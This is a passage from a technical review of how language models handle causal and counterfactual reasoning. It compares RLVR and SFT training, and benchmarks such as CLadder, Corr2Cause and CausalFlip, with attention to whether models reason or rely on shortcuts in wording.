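This rival rule replaces Bill's happiness with the two things that normally cause it. It ignores any supposition about Bill, so it is wrong whenever Cory has fewer than nine candies, which happens at two thirds of parties. The rule is therefore a bigger problem in the plain chain than in the chain with a direct effect, yet deduction worked better in the plain chain.

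The explanation can still hold if the model knows the graph. In the plain chain, the graph has no arrow to Cory from Anna or from Bill's candies, which excludes the rival rule. The training examples pair every number of candies for Cory with both a happy and an unhappy Bill, which is enough to work out Cory's rule. In the chain with a direct effect, the graph allows Cory's happiness to depend on both Anna and Bill, and no example pairs a happy Anna with an unhappy Bill.

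But nobody gives the model a graph. It could learn the graph only from the rules in the story, and a model that has understood those rules does not need examples to work them out.

### Evidence against the explanation

The training examples leave open only what happens when Anna is happy and Bill is not. This gap matters at parties where Bill starts out happy, so it affects judgements of necessity. Judgements of sufficiency concern parties where Bill and Cory are both unhappy. Anna must also be unhappy at those parties, and the examples do include parties where Bill is happy and Anna is not. If missing information were the problem, training should have improved the sufficiency rate and left the necessity rate high.

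The reported results are the opposite. Better factual answers may explain the improvement in the necessity rate, as Hüyük and colleagues suggest, but they cannot explain why the sufficiency rate got worse. The researchers' fuller account also assumes that Bill's happiness is sufficient for Cory's. That is true in the plain chain but never in this one, because Anna is unhappy whenever Bill is, and cheering up Bill alone does not make Cory happy.

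In effect-based deduction on the same chain, the model trains on Anna's and Bill's effects on Cory and is tested on Anna's effect on Bill. For any given question, the correct training answer never depends on how many candies Bill has, so these answers cannot teach the model that his threshold is seven. By the same argument about missing information, the model should also fail this test, but it partly succeeded.

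The pattern is reversed in the download scenario, where consistency feedback reduced the average error rate for cause-based deduction from 53.1% to 28.2%. Effect-based deduction, the easier of the two at the candy party, improved much less. This is unexpected because cause-based deduction should be at least as hard here as at the candy party. The download scenario also has a direct effect, since a larger file takes longer whether or not Windows restarts. Training on file size never includes a short download interrupted by a restart or a long one without a restart, and every counterfactual question about the restart requires one or the other.

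That fall in errors isn't good evidence of deduction either. The restart seldom changes the answer, so a model could do well by ignoring the supposition. The model trained with DPO on factual questions alone did best on the counterfactual questions, getting 20.0% wrong, compared with 38.6% for DPO on both kinds and 40.5% for consistency feedback. This makes sense if it mostly repeated its factual answers.

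### The rule is in the prompt

Since the prompt states that Cory needs both Anna and Bill, the model could have answered without learning anything about Cory from the examples. One possibility is that it learned a pattern for answering and applied that instead of the stated rule. A simple pattern fits every counterfactual training question about Anna in the chain with a direct effect:

- If the question supposes that a guest is happy, answer "yes".
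- If it supposes that a guest is not happy, answer "yes" only if the guest it asks about has enough candies.

This pattern gives the right answer about Bill's effect on Cory whenever the question is what would happen if Bill were unhappy. It fails only when Anna, Bill and Cory all have too few candies and the question is what would happen if Bill were happy. This happens in 1/9 of parties, all of which count towards the sufficiency rate. If the factual answers are right, the necessity rate is therefore 0 and the sufficiency rate is 11%. This matches the direction of the reported results, in which necessity improved and sufficiency got worse.

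It also fits the better results in the plain chain, where supposing that a guest is happy always makes the guests further along happy too. The first half of the pattern therefore still holds for Bill and Cory. Across both chains, it fails only for Bill's effect on Cory in the chain with a direct effect. The second half fails only for Anna's effect on Cory in the plain chain, because Bill's own candies can make Cory happy without her.

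In other experiments, training has made models disregard rules they had just been given. In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026), small models had to solve problems under altered rules, such as doing addition before multiplication. Models trained only on whether the final answer was right often restated the new rule correctly and then calculated in the usual order. The gap in performance between normal and altered rules consistently narrowed when training also assessed the intermediate steps. The feedback for Phi-3 mini likewise depends only on whether each "yes" or "no" is right. The comparison is imperfect because models learn the usual order of arithmetic operations from a vast amount of text, whereas Phi-3 mini would have to learn the candy party pattern from a few hundred examples.

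*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) tested shortcuts more directly by planting them. In one experiment, a value in the worked solution matched the right answer in every training example but not in the test. A model trained on these solutions was right in 7.0% of test cases, and its answer matched the planted value in 92.7%. Nobody planted the shortcut in the candy party, so there is no equivalent record of how often Phi-3 mini followed it.

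A third possibility is that Phi-3 mini could not extract the rules from the text reliably enough to use them. Hüyük and colleagues asked the untrained model to turn each applied scenario into equations, with the candy party as a worked example. Its equations for breast cancer defined several variables twice and ended up giving every patient surgery and none therapy. Its equations for the power line represented the six specific faults correctly but left out the two general types, so there was no variable to intervene on for questions about those types. Its equations for the download built the restart into the total time, so they could not be used to work out what would happen without one. Astorga and colleagues regard this kind of extraction and the number of steps in a large system as the two reasons why causal questions stay hard when all the rules are known.

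The prompts ask for very short answers, which may make this worse by leaving little room to apply the rules step by step. Lu and colleagues found that, on small counterfactual problems without randomness, models trained to reason first did better than models trained to answer directly, but they did worse on harder problems.

Error rates alone cannot decide between these possibilities. *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026), which reports failures on specific rules in fine-tuned models, makes a similar point about its own results: they are consistent with a shortcut, but behaviour alone does not identify what a model has learned internally. Better-chosen questions could still narrow the options. In the chain with a direct effect, two parties separate the rule that leaves out Bill from the answer pattern:

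| Candies for Anna, Bill, Cory | Supposition | Is Cory happy? | Rule that leaves out Bill | Answer pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 3, 2 | Bill is not happy | no | **yes** | no |
| 3, 4, 2 | Bill is happy | no | no | **yes** |

A model that fails mainly at parties like the first probably lacks the information that Cory needs Bill as well as Anna. One that fails mainly at parties like the second has probably learned to treat a happy friend as enough. Errors at both would suggest that the model has trouble reading the rules or combining them. The existing experiment already generates both kinds of party, which make up 4/9 and 1/9 of contexts respectively, so separating them would take no new training.

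## Testing on new graphs, question types and subjects

Every transfer test in the candy party scenario keeps the same story and rules, so a pattern that fits the training questions can also fit some of the test questions. Training on many sets of rules and testing on new ones prevents this, because no single threshold or answer pattern carries over. Studies that do this differ in what else they change. The table lists the main changes in rough order of how much they make the test differ from the training, with an equivalent for the candy party.

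| What is new in the test | Equivalent at the candy party |
|---|---|
| Length | Eight guests instead of four |
| Number of hidden inputs | The story leaves out three candy counts instead of one |
| Control logic | The host hands out candies in rounds until someone is happy |
| Question level | Training asks what happens if someone makes Anna unhappy, and the test asks how likely Dave is to be happy given that Anna is not |
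| Subject | Similar rules describe patients and treatments |

This order predicts difficulty poorly. In the experiments below, some models lost almost no accuracy on a new level of question, but got about nine in ten problems wrong when the test replaced if-else rules with loops.

### From if-else rules to loops

Vashishtha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on short programs with one hidden input and simple if-else rules. They tested the models on other problems with hidden values: new programs of the same kind, longer programs with more nested rules, programs with three hidden inputs, programs with while loops, and word problems like the one about Ravi's catering trays.

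For SFT, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote worked solutions to 5,500 training problems and the smaller models learned to imitate them. For RLVR, the smaller models wrote their own solutions and earned a reward only if their list of possible outputs was complete and correct. These are the percentages of exact matches on the programs:

| Model size | Training | Same kind of program | Longer if-else | Three hidden inputs | While loops |
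|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 5.3 | 12.8 | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| | SFT | 44.4 | 32.0 | 20.7 | 2.4 |
| | RLVR | 20.2 | 39.6 | 25.2 | 4.2 |
| 3B | none | 11.8 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| | SFT | 53.2 | 34.7 | 21.6 | 2.2 |
| | RLVR | 55.2 | 39.3 | 35.9 | 10.5 |
| 7B | none | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| | SFT | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| | RLVR | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |

RLVR beat SFT on every transfer test at every model size, even at 1.5B, where SFT scored more than twice as high as RLVR on the kind of program used in training.

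In experiments by Vashishtha and colleagues, SFT transferred less well than RLVR, and hardly at all to loops and word problems. They summarise this as SFT lowering accuracy on tasks unlike those in training, but on programs SFT raised seven of the nine transfer scores and lowered only the while-loop scores of the two larger models, by 0.5 and 1.2 points. On word problems, they report that SFT consistently failed, while RLVR brought improvements that grew with model size.

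Exact match also overstates some of the improvement. The training programs often have several right answers, so models learn to list them all. On longer if-else programs, SFT raised the 7B model's exact-match score by 13.5 points but raised its F1 score, which gives credit for incomplete lists, by only 6.5 points. Part of the exact-match improvement probably came from more complete lists.

### Why loops stay hard

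RLVR more than doubled the 7B model's score on while loops, but the model still got 92% of them wrong. The 3B model did slightly better. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 69.1% on the if-else programs and 63.1% on loops. After RLVR, the 7B model nearly matched it on if-else programs but scored 55 points lower on loops.

One of the test programs has a loop that keeps two running totals. On each pass, numbered from 0, it adds the hidden number and the pass number to the first total, and twice the pass number to the second. If the first total is then larger than the second, the program subtracts 5 from the first. After x passes, it adds the two totals together, divides by 5 and rounds down. In the prompt, x = 10 gave 36, and the question is what x = 8 would have given. The hidden number must be 9, because a hidden number of 8 would have given 35 for x = 10, and a hidden number of 10 would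 have given 37. The answer is therefore 23. Finding the hidden number by trial means following both totals through ten passes for each candidate.

A model can therefore plan the right inference and still get the calculation wrong. Ratings by o4-mini suggest that this often happened after RLVR. The RLVR models got the highest ratings for planning on all four kinds of program, but their ratings for calculation fell sharply on loops and on programs with three hidden inputs. The SFT models' planning ratings also fell on unfamiliar programs. There, the models tended either to try every hidden value, which o4-mini had instructions to mark down, or simply to assume one.

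The response limit during training may also have contributed. Vashishtha and colleagues allowed only 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per response during RLVR, which left little room to follow a loop for several candidates. The test allowed 16,000 tokens, but a model that had learned to be brief might not have used them.

The two methods also involved very different amounts of training. RLVR used 576,000 attempted solutions (1,500 steps of 16 problems, with 24 attempts at each problem), while SFT went through its 5,500 solutions twice. RLVR worked better as Vashishtha and colleagues ran it, but the experiment does not show whether it would with equal computing time.

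### From one level of question to another

Lu and colleagues kept the form of their ten-variable probability problems fixed and varied the level of the question (association, intervention or counterfactual). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 8,000 questions from one level and tested them on all three, always with new graphs.

The RLVR models wrote out their reasoning before answering, while the SFT models gave only the answer. The scores below are the percentage of answers from each version of the 7B model that were within 0.01 of the correct probability. They exclude questions where the observation or intervention did not measurably change the answer.

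| Training of the 7B model | Intervention test | Association test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With written reasoning** | | | |
| None | 51.0 | 18.6 | 7.3 |
| RLVR on intervention | 90.4 | 39.7 | 12.5 |
| RLVR on association | 87.5 | 57.4 | 14.7 |
| RLVR on counterfactual | 86.3 | 40.9 | 13.6 |
| **Answer only** | | | |
| None | 14.3 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| SFT on intervention | 58.2 | 34.7 | 6.3 |
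| SFT on association | 60.7 | 40.4 | 9.6 |
| SFT on counterfactual | 60.1 | 24.0 | 15.3 |

The level of the training questions made little difference to scores on intervention questions. After RLVR on association questions, the model scored within three points of what it reached by training on intervention questions. But on association questions, the model scored nearly 18 points lower after training on intervention questions than after training on association questions. This is probably because association questions also require the calculations needed for intervention questions, while intervention questions give no practice in working backwards from an observation.

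Counterfactual scores stayed low whatever the training, and RLVR on counterfactual questions did not produce the highest ones. This was also true of the 32B model, which answered 18.1% of counterfactual questions correctly after RLVR on association questions and 16.4% after RLVR on counterfactual ones.

Lu and colleagues looked through samples of the written solutions and found none that used a suitable method, such as a twin network. A twin network contains two copies of the graph, one for what happened and one for the imagined case. The copies share hidden inputs, so an observation in one affects predictions in the other. Explaining twin networks in the prompt did not noticeably improve the results.

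The training questions may partly explain this result. Only 712 of the 8,000 counterfactual test questions passed the filter, and Lu and colleagues did not filter the training questions. If the training questions had a similar make-up, a model could earn the reward on about nine in ten of them while ignoring at least part of the question. The 32B model scores 16.4% on the test questions that passed the filter and 73.3% when the test also includes those that did not.

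### Why RLVR needs a model that sometimes succeeds

The 3B model did worse with RLVR than with SFT at all three levels when the training and test questions came from the same level. On intervention questions, for example, it scored 50.0% with RLVR and 56.4% with SFT. Its results for transfer between levels were mixed. The 7B and 32B models transferred better with RLVR than with SFT in every direction.

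The written solutions suggest why. Answering one of these questions usually requires adding up probabilities over the possible values of other variables. Before training, the 3B model attempted this in most of its solutions but rarely got the right answer. After RLVR, it stated a probability without calculating it in at least 80% of the sampled solutions at each level. Its reasoning had seldom earned a reward, so training did little to reinforce it.

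The 32B model, by contrast, already got 89.4% of intervention questions right with written reasoning and no extra training. It got 69.8% after SFT on answers alone and 97.4% after RLVR. Most of RLVR's lead over SFT at this size was therefore present before the training began.

### Separating the reasoning from the training method

The RLVR models in these comparisons can write out their reasoning and the SFT models can't, so the difference in their results might have little to do with reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues tested this by giving the 7B model a form of SFT that includes reasoning. They had the untrained model attempt each training problem 32 times, kept the solutions with correct answers, and trained the model on those.

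Their results for intervention questions depend on how many variables affect the answer:

| Training on intervention questions | 1–2 variables | 3–4 variables | 5–10 variables | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 99.1% | 13.1% | 16.4% | 58.2% |
| SFT on the model's own correct reasoning | 96.6% | 70.3% | 21.6% | 75.8% |
| RLVR | 99.9% | 91.6% | 58.6% | 90.4% |

All three methods work on the easiest questions. With three or four variables, written reasoning accounts for 57 of the 78 points of RLVR's advantage (the gap between the top and bottom rows), but with five or more it accounts for only 5 of 42.

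This may be because SFT can use only problems the model has already solved. Before training, the model got 16% of the largest problems right, so it had few good solutions to learn from. In RLVR, the model keeps producing new solutions as it improves, and it also learns from its wrong answers. The experiment doesn't show which of these matters more.

The model's method also changed. On the largest intervention problems, o4-mini classified 40% of the untrained model's solutions as dealing with one or two variables at a time, rather than writing one long formula or stopping at the immediate causes. After RLVR, this share rose to 97.5%, and the share of solutions with a derivation error fell from 85% to 48%.

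In five of the six directions between levels, RLVR also transferred better than SFT on the model's own reasoning. For example, after training on association questions, the model got 87.5% of intervention questions right with RLVR and 70.2% with this form of SFT. The exception was transfer from intervention to association questions, where the model got 42.1% right with SFT and 39.7% with RLVR.

In Vashishtha and colleagues' experiment, RLVR transferred better than SFT even though the SFT models also wrote out their reasoning. Written reasoning therefore cannot explain all of RLVR's advantage in either study. But the SFT models in this experiment imitated a larger model, so they had to learn from solutions unlike their own.

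The strict marking also favours models that write out their reasoning. A model that estimates 0.55 when the correct probability is 0.52 gets no credit, although it has learned something. Lu and colleagues found that the SFT models trained on answers alone were often approximately right, so they score lower partly because their answers are imprecise.

### Back to small puzzles

Lu and colleagues also gave the models trained on counterfactual questions 790 much simpler questions from CLadder, a 2023 benchmark of causal questions. These have three or four variables and rules without randomness, so they are the study's closest equivalent to the candy party. One has the odd rule that a room is dark if someone blows out the candle or if the candle has wax. Lu and colleagues rewrote the stories as formal descriptions to match the training questions.

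| Model size | With reasoning, before training | After RLVR | Answer only, before training | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 40.5% | 64.1% | 47.1% | 48.7% |
| 7B | 67.5% | 84.9% | 43.0% | 61.1% |
| 32B | 99.0% | 99.7% | 81.4% | 70.6% |

The 32B model got almost everything right when it wrote out its reasoning, even before training. But it scored below 20% on the ten-variable counterfactuals, so success on a puzzle of this size is weak evidence that a model can solve larger problems that involve probabilities.

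SFT on answers alone lowered the 32B model's score by almost 11 points, which is clearer evidence that SFT can harm transfer than any of the scores for programs. However, the same training improved the 7B model.

### Starting small and moving to medicine

A model that rarely solves hard problems can train on easier ones first. Astorga and colleagues trained a 3B Qwen2.5 model on causal models written as programs, with nonsense words for variable names. The model first attempted intervention and counterfactual questions about systems of two variables. A program checked its solutions, and the model trained on the correct ones. The improved model then repeated this process with systems of four variables, then six and eight.

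With the same number of questions, this method worked better than having the original model attempt systems of all sizes at the start. It also worked better than training on only the smallest or only the largest systems. The method is a form of SFT, but as in RLVR, the model learns from solutions it writes as it improves.

The test used new systems of one to ten variables, some with nonsense names and some about medicine. The medical systems were a new subject for the trained model. The scores average intervention and counterfactual questions:

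| Model | Nonsense names | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

Training added 24 points on nonsense systems and 13 on medical ones, so about half the improvement carried over to the new subject. The trained model overtook the larger Qwen2.5-7B on both tests, but Qwen3-4B, a newer model without this training, scored higher on the medical test. A 3B Llama model improved similarly, by 30 points on nonsense systems and 17 on medical ones.

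GPT-5.5's scores are surprisingly low for a leading model working through short programs. Astorga and colleagues did not control for differences in how the models ran, so the scores are weak evidence about the limits of current models.

An answer is marked correct only if it gets every variable right, so a model that got each of ten variables right 80% of the time, independently, would get all ten right in only 11% of cases. The marking is more lenient when several counterfactual outcomes fit the observed facts. Any one of them counts as correct, whereas Vashishtha and colleagues require the full list. This leniency may help explain why the trained 3B model did better on counterfactual questions about nonsense systems (43.5%) than on intervention questions (34.9%).

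In a related experiment with a 7B model, training helped with systems larger than any it had covered, but scores on them stayed low. On counterfactual questions about systems with ten variables, the score rose from 3.0% to 9.2%, compared with a rise from 85.8% to 94.5% for systems with one variable.

### Learning from code, answering in prose

Astorga and colleagues also tested the 3B model on medical systems described in prose, which changes the subject and the form of the problem. Averaged over all sizes, the untrained model got about 12% of these questions right. Training on prose descriptions of nonsense systems raised this to 19%, and training on the code versions raised it to 31%.

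Training on code unexpectedly prepared the model for prose better than training on prose did. Astorga and colleagues suggest that code gives the model a foundation that carries over to other forms. Another possible explanation is that the model solved fewer of the prose problems during training and so had fewer correct solutions to learn from. Training on code and then on prose gave the best result, 34%, but used twice as many questions.

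These results, and the transfer from programs to word problems in Vashishtha and colleagues' experiment, suggest that practice on code can help with causal questions in prose. In both studies, the prose follows a regular pattern and a program generates the right answers. A story with irrelevant details, or with rules left to common sense, would be a harder test.

### When the model has to learn the rules from examples

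All the prompts so far state the rules. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* instead trains language models on written examples from an invented world with a known causal graph and yes/no rules. In the candy party example, a model would read about thousands of parties without being told anyone's threshold, then answer what would happen if someone made Anna unhappy.

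The models learned individual rules. They also coped with changes in how often different situations occurred, if training included some examples of the new mix. They had trouble combining rules into new causal chains, handling new scenario structures and using what they had learned in related tasks. The paper concludes that current models learn local causal facts without forming an accurate model of the whole system.

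The difficulty with chains is the most informative of these failures, because the models had learned individual links. In the candy party's plain chain, the equivalent would be learning how Anna affects Bill and how Bill affects Cory, but failing to work out how Anna affects Cory. However, such a model has to recall both links from training, whereas Phi-3 mini had them in its prompt, so the model could fail at recalling the links or at combining them.

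The examples may also not be enough to determine the answer, because records of ordinary parties cannot show whether cheering up Cory would help Dave. Examples in which somebody cheers up Cory would show this.

*Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) tests how much training on examples of interventions helps a model predict the results of new ones. It trains a small model, with 25.7 million parameters, on invented causal systems and varies the share of training examples that come from interventions. The systems include an unobserved common cause, which can make the correlation between two variables misrepresent the effect of one on the other. Some of the tests use graphs of 13 to 16 variables, while training covered only 5 to 12.

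## Separating reasoning from familiar wording and prior knowledge

Even on new graphs and new types of question, a model can answer correctly without reasoning in two ways. It can use general knowledge, which an invented story like the candy party mostly prevents. It can also match the wording to a similar question from training and repeat that question's answer. The candy party does little to prevent this, because all its questions follow the same few templates.

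### One calculation, three stories

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, puts the same calculation into different stories, so it can show whether a model relies on general knowledge. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) lists the four parts of a CLadder question: a causal graph of yes/no variables, a query about it, a program that computes the answer, and a template that turns the graph and query into text.

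*Vernier* (Yu, 2026) gives a typical question. A husband sets the alarm with probability 77%. The alarm rings with probability 76% if he sets it and 26% if he does not. Is the alarm less likely to ring than to stay silent? The probability that it rings is 0.77 × 0.76 + 0.23 × 0.26 = 0.645, so the answer is no.

The names play no part in the calculation, so CLadder can change them. Suppose a graph has a single arrow, and the effect has a probability of 76% with the cause and 26% without it. The question is whether the cause makes the effect more likely. Here are three invented stories in the style of CLadder's versions:

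| Version | Cause and effect | Answer that prior knowledge suggests | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | smoking, lung disease | yes | yes |
| Anti-commonsense | smoking, living past 90 | no | yes |
| Nonsense | blenk, torvid | none | yes |

A model that does the calculation should score the same on all three versions, while one that answers from world knowledge should do well on the commonsense version, do badly on the anti-commonsense one, and have to guess on the nonsense one.

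The original benchmark has about 10,000 questions on association, intervention and counterfactuals. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) reports that GPT-4 got 62% right in 2023 and the first LLaMA model 44%, when guessing would give about 50%. Jin and colleagues found that using nonsense words made almost no difference to accuracy.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, tested GPT-5.5 on the full public release, which has 41,748 questions, and on new questions from the same generator. They set the model to a medium level of reasoning:

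| Set of questions | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday stories, "easy" | 10,559 | 94.2% |
| Everyday stories, "hard" | 10,556 | 94.5% |
| Nonsense | 10,240 | 94.1% |
| Anti-commonsense | 10,392 | 95.2% |
| Newly generated | 9,866 | 94.7% |

The "hard" set reverses the direction of the effects in the "easy" set. GPT-5.5 did no worse when a story contradicted common sense, so prior knowledge of the subject cannot explain its score. It also did no worse on the new questions than on the public ones, which is evidence against memorisation of individual questions.

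### Smaller models and familiar names

The models that Yu and Zhou tested depended more on variable names. They took 1,500 commonsense questions from CLadder and replaced the variable names with placeholders such as X1 and X2, leaving the numbers and the rest of the text unchanged. Across five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, average accuracy on intervention questions fell from 61.8% to 54.2%. Accuracy fell by 21 points on stories about vaccines and 12 points on stories about smoking, but rose by 9 points on stories about water. Nine larger models lost 6.7 points on average.

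This pattern suggests that the models relied on prior knowledge about vaccines and smoking. But a model might also lose accuracy because placeholders make a question harder to read. In Yu's example, the alarm question becomes one about "X2 that don't set the X3" and the probability of "ringing X3".

Yu and Zhou argue against this explanation because accuracy on association questions did not fall. However, the models had scored only 50.8% on those questions with the original names, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A better check is CLadder's nonsense version, where swapping the nonsense words for placeholders made almost no difference on average. Placeholders therefore seem no harder to read than nonsense words, although both may be harder than ordinary English.

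The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-5.5, a strong model that could reason before answering, lost no accuracy with nonsense words, so the drop may reflect how smaller models answer immediately rather than a general limit.

Yu and Zhou found larger falls when they replaced every noun in two multiple-choice benchmarks, CRASS and e-CARE. The nine larger models lost 29.6 points on CRASS and 18.0 on e-CARE. But these benchmarks test everyday causal knowledge, and a question may not contain enough information to answer it once its nouns are replaced. CLadder questions include the numbers needed for the calculation, so they suit this test better.

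Training on both original and placeholder names can close the accuracy gap between them. Yu trained Qwen2.5-7B on CLadder questions in both forms. On held-out questions, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 86.8% with the original names and from 54.5% to 89.3% with placeholders. Training on the original names alone slightly widened the gap. Training on both forms only partly closed the gap on CRASS, which was not part of the training, where it shrank from 34 to 25 points.

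### Patterns that the generator leaves behind

Changing the names does not remove patterns in the rest of the text. Clarke and colleagues found several in CLadder. Many intervention questions give the probability of the effect without the cause and then with it, and ask whether the cause makes the effect more or less likely. Comparing the first two numbers nearly always gives the right answer, even when the text contains seven numbers and a complicated graph. In questions about collider bias, two variables share an effect but do not influence each other, so the answer depends only on whether the question asks if one affects the other or if it does not.

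To measure how many questions could be answered from such patterns, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier that combines many decision trees. Its inputs included the length of the question, whether the first number was larger than the second, and whether certain phrases appeared. It got 87% of questions right, even though it could not represent a causal graph.

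Clarke and colleagues conclude that strong language models have most likely learned the same kind of pattern from CLadder questions in their training data. The benchmark has been public since 2023 and exists in many copies, and newer models have scored steadily higher on it. They also mention another study in which OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text unprompted. A generator can make new questions indefinitely, but a model that has learned its patterns will do well on those too unless the patterns change.

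The results for separate question types complicate this conclusion:

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.5, medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an intervention | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Overall probability, as in the alarm question | 93.8% | 82.8% | 98.9% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| Counterfactual with fixed rules | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% |

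The last type is the closest to the candy party. Neither the random forest nor a second version that used a numerical summary of the whole text did better than guessing on it. GPT-5.5 got 94% right, and 24 percentage points of that came from reasoning before it answered. The text may contain subtler patterns that neither classifier could detect, but the ones Clarke and colleagues identified do not explain this result.

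Clarke and colleagues also removed the description of the graph and the background conditions from the questions, which lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. They take this as evidence that the models were not reasoning causally, since the graph should determine how to calculate the answer. The alarm question, though, can be answered correctly from its three probabilities without using the graph. About a quarter of their questions are of this type or ask about correlation, which also requires no causal graph.

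Clarke and colleagues expected accuracy to fall to 50% when they deleted some or all of the probabilities, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. A sensible guess can beat chance when one of two numbers remains or when the story is about something familiar, and questions about collider bias need no numbers. The models may have used patterns in the generator, but this other information would have helped them too.

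The strongest evidence that answers depend on wording comes from deleting single words. In one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy over 100 attempts from 100% to about 0%. On an almost identical question with different names, the model was right only 8% of the time even with no words deleted. These unstable answers probably came from the model without extended reasoning, because with medium reasoning it got 99% of questions of this type right.

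### A disputed test on a second benchmark

Models that had learned only CLadder's patterns should fail on a similar benchmark built with a different generator. Clarke and colleagues tested this with CounterBench, a set of 1,200 counterfactual questions with invented names, and found that leading models scored about 50%. GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% even with medium reasoning.

Other tests of CounterBench have given much higher scores, including 77–86% for six leading models (Wang, Du and colleagues). The prompt may explain much of the difference, since Clarke and colleagues asked for a one-word answer. In the original study, *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o scored 52.8% with a plain prompt and 75.8% when told to extract the graph and work through the problem in stages. The study's own prompt, which adds a step for checking and backtracking, brought Gemini 1.5 Flash to about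 90%. A model can therefore score near chance on this benchmark even if it is able to solve most of the questions.

Clarke and colleagues found that training four open models on 4,000 CLadder questions also raised the models' CounterBench scores from about 50% to between 59% and 72%. The random forest scored 79% on CounterBench, so the two benchmarks may share patterns in their wording, and the improvement is weak evidence of reasoning.

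Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping the generator private or, otherwise, always reporting the score of a simple classifier trained on the public questions. For the candy party, an equivalent classifier would see the four candy counts and the supposition but not the rules. It could learn the thresholds from examples, so a fine-tuned language model's score would count as evidence of reasoning only if the model beat this classifier on a new causal relation.

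### Renaming and paraphrasing after training

Another way to detect reliance on wording is to train a model on one form of a question and test it on another. Jin, Liu and colleagues did this in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), using Corr2Cause, a benchmark of 207,972 questions about graphs of two to six variables.

Each question lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, then makes a causal claim. The model has to decide whether the claim follows. Suppose that across many parties, Anna's and Bill's moods are each correlated with Dave's but independent of each other. If no other variables are involved, only one graph fits, with arrows from Anna and Bill to Dave, so the claim that Anna directly affects Dave follows. If Anna's and Bill's moods were instead correlated, but independent once Dave's was known, three graphs would fit. In one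 of them Dave affects both of the others, so the claim would not follow.

About 19% of the claims are valid, so a model could reach about 81% accuracy by rejecting every claim. Jin and colleagues therefore use an F1 score, which combines the fraction of accepted claims that are valid with the fraction of valid claims that the model accepts. Random guessing scores about 20. Without training on the task, GPT-4 scored 29, and the best of the 17 models tested scored 33.

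Fine-tuning raised the best scores to almost 95. Jin and colleagues then made two changes to the test questions. They paraphrased the causal claim, and separately they reversed the alphabet, so that A became Z and B became Y. Neither change affects the right answers. These are the F1 scores of four of the fine-tuned models, all now superseded:

| Model | Original wording | Claim paraphrased | Variables renamed |
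|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT2-Large | 94.3 | 56.0 | 32.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.9 | 52.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5 | 65.0 | 47.0 |

All the fine-tuned models lost much of their score. The renaming result is more informative because it changes only the letters that stand for the variables and leaves the rest of each sentence as it was in training. That change would not affect the answers of a model that worked out the graph.

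After the variables were renamed, RoBERTa seems to have stopped recognising patterns that it knew in their original form. It found only 30% of the valid claims about indirect causes, but 91% of the claims it accepted were valid. These results do not fit well with another possible explanation, that the model had learned the direction of causation from the alphabet. The program that builds the graphs puts the variables in order and allows arrows only from earlier ones to later ones. If the letters follow that order, a model could learn that A tends to cause B and never the reverse. Reversing the alphabet would then mislead it, and it would accept many false claims.

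The paraphrase test is harder to interpret. The training questions used one fixed sentence for each kind of causal claim, so a model never had to understand any other wording. Failure on this test shows that the training did not produce a skill that works when the phrasing changes, but it does not show whether the model worked out the wrong graph or misread the claim.

Breaking the task into steps may avoid the problem. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, prompted models with a series of smaller questions that follow a standard algorithm for finding causal graphs. This improved five models' results on Corr2Cause, and the improvement held when the variables were renamed or the claims reworded.

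### Similar questions with opposite answers

Renaming changes the wording and keeps the answer. Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, do the reverse, pairing questions that look alike but have opposite answers. One pair concerns umbrella sales, traffic jams and the monsoon season:

| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Will an increase in umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season? | no |
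| Will the monsoon season cause an increase in umbrella sales and traffic jams? | yes |

The monsoon causes both of the other events, and neither of those causes the other. One question from each pair goes into the training set and its partner into the test set. A model that repeats the answer it learned for these three events will always get the test question wrong.

If all pairs were like this one, a model could learn that the answer to the first form of question is always "no". Half of the pairs therefore use events with a different structure. For example, typing practice does increase typing speed during "city budget week", and city budget week causes neither, so the answers are reversed.

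Wang, Zhu and Li trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on three sets of questions. The confounder set has a common cause, as in the monsoon example. The chain set has one event that affects another through a third, and the collider set has two causes of one effect. Each test had 1,000 questions:

| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
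| Written reasoning and answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Written reasoning, gradually dropped from the training target | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

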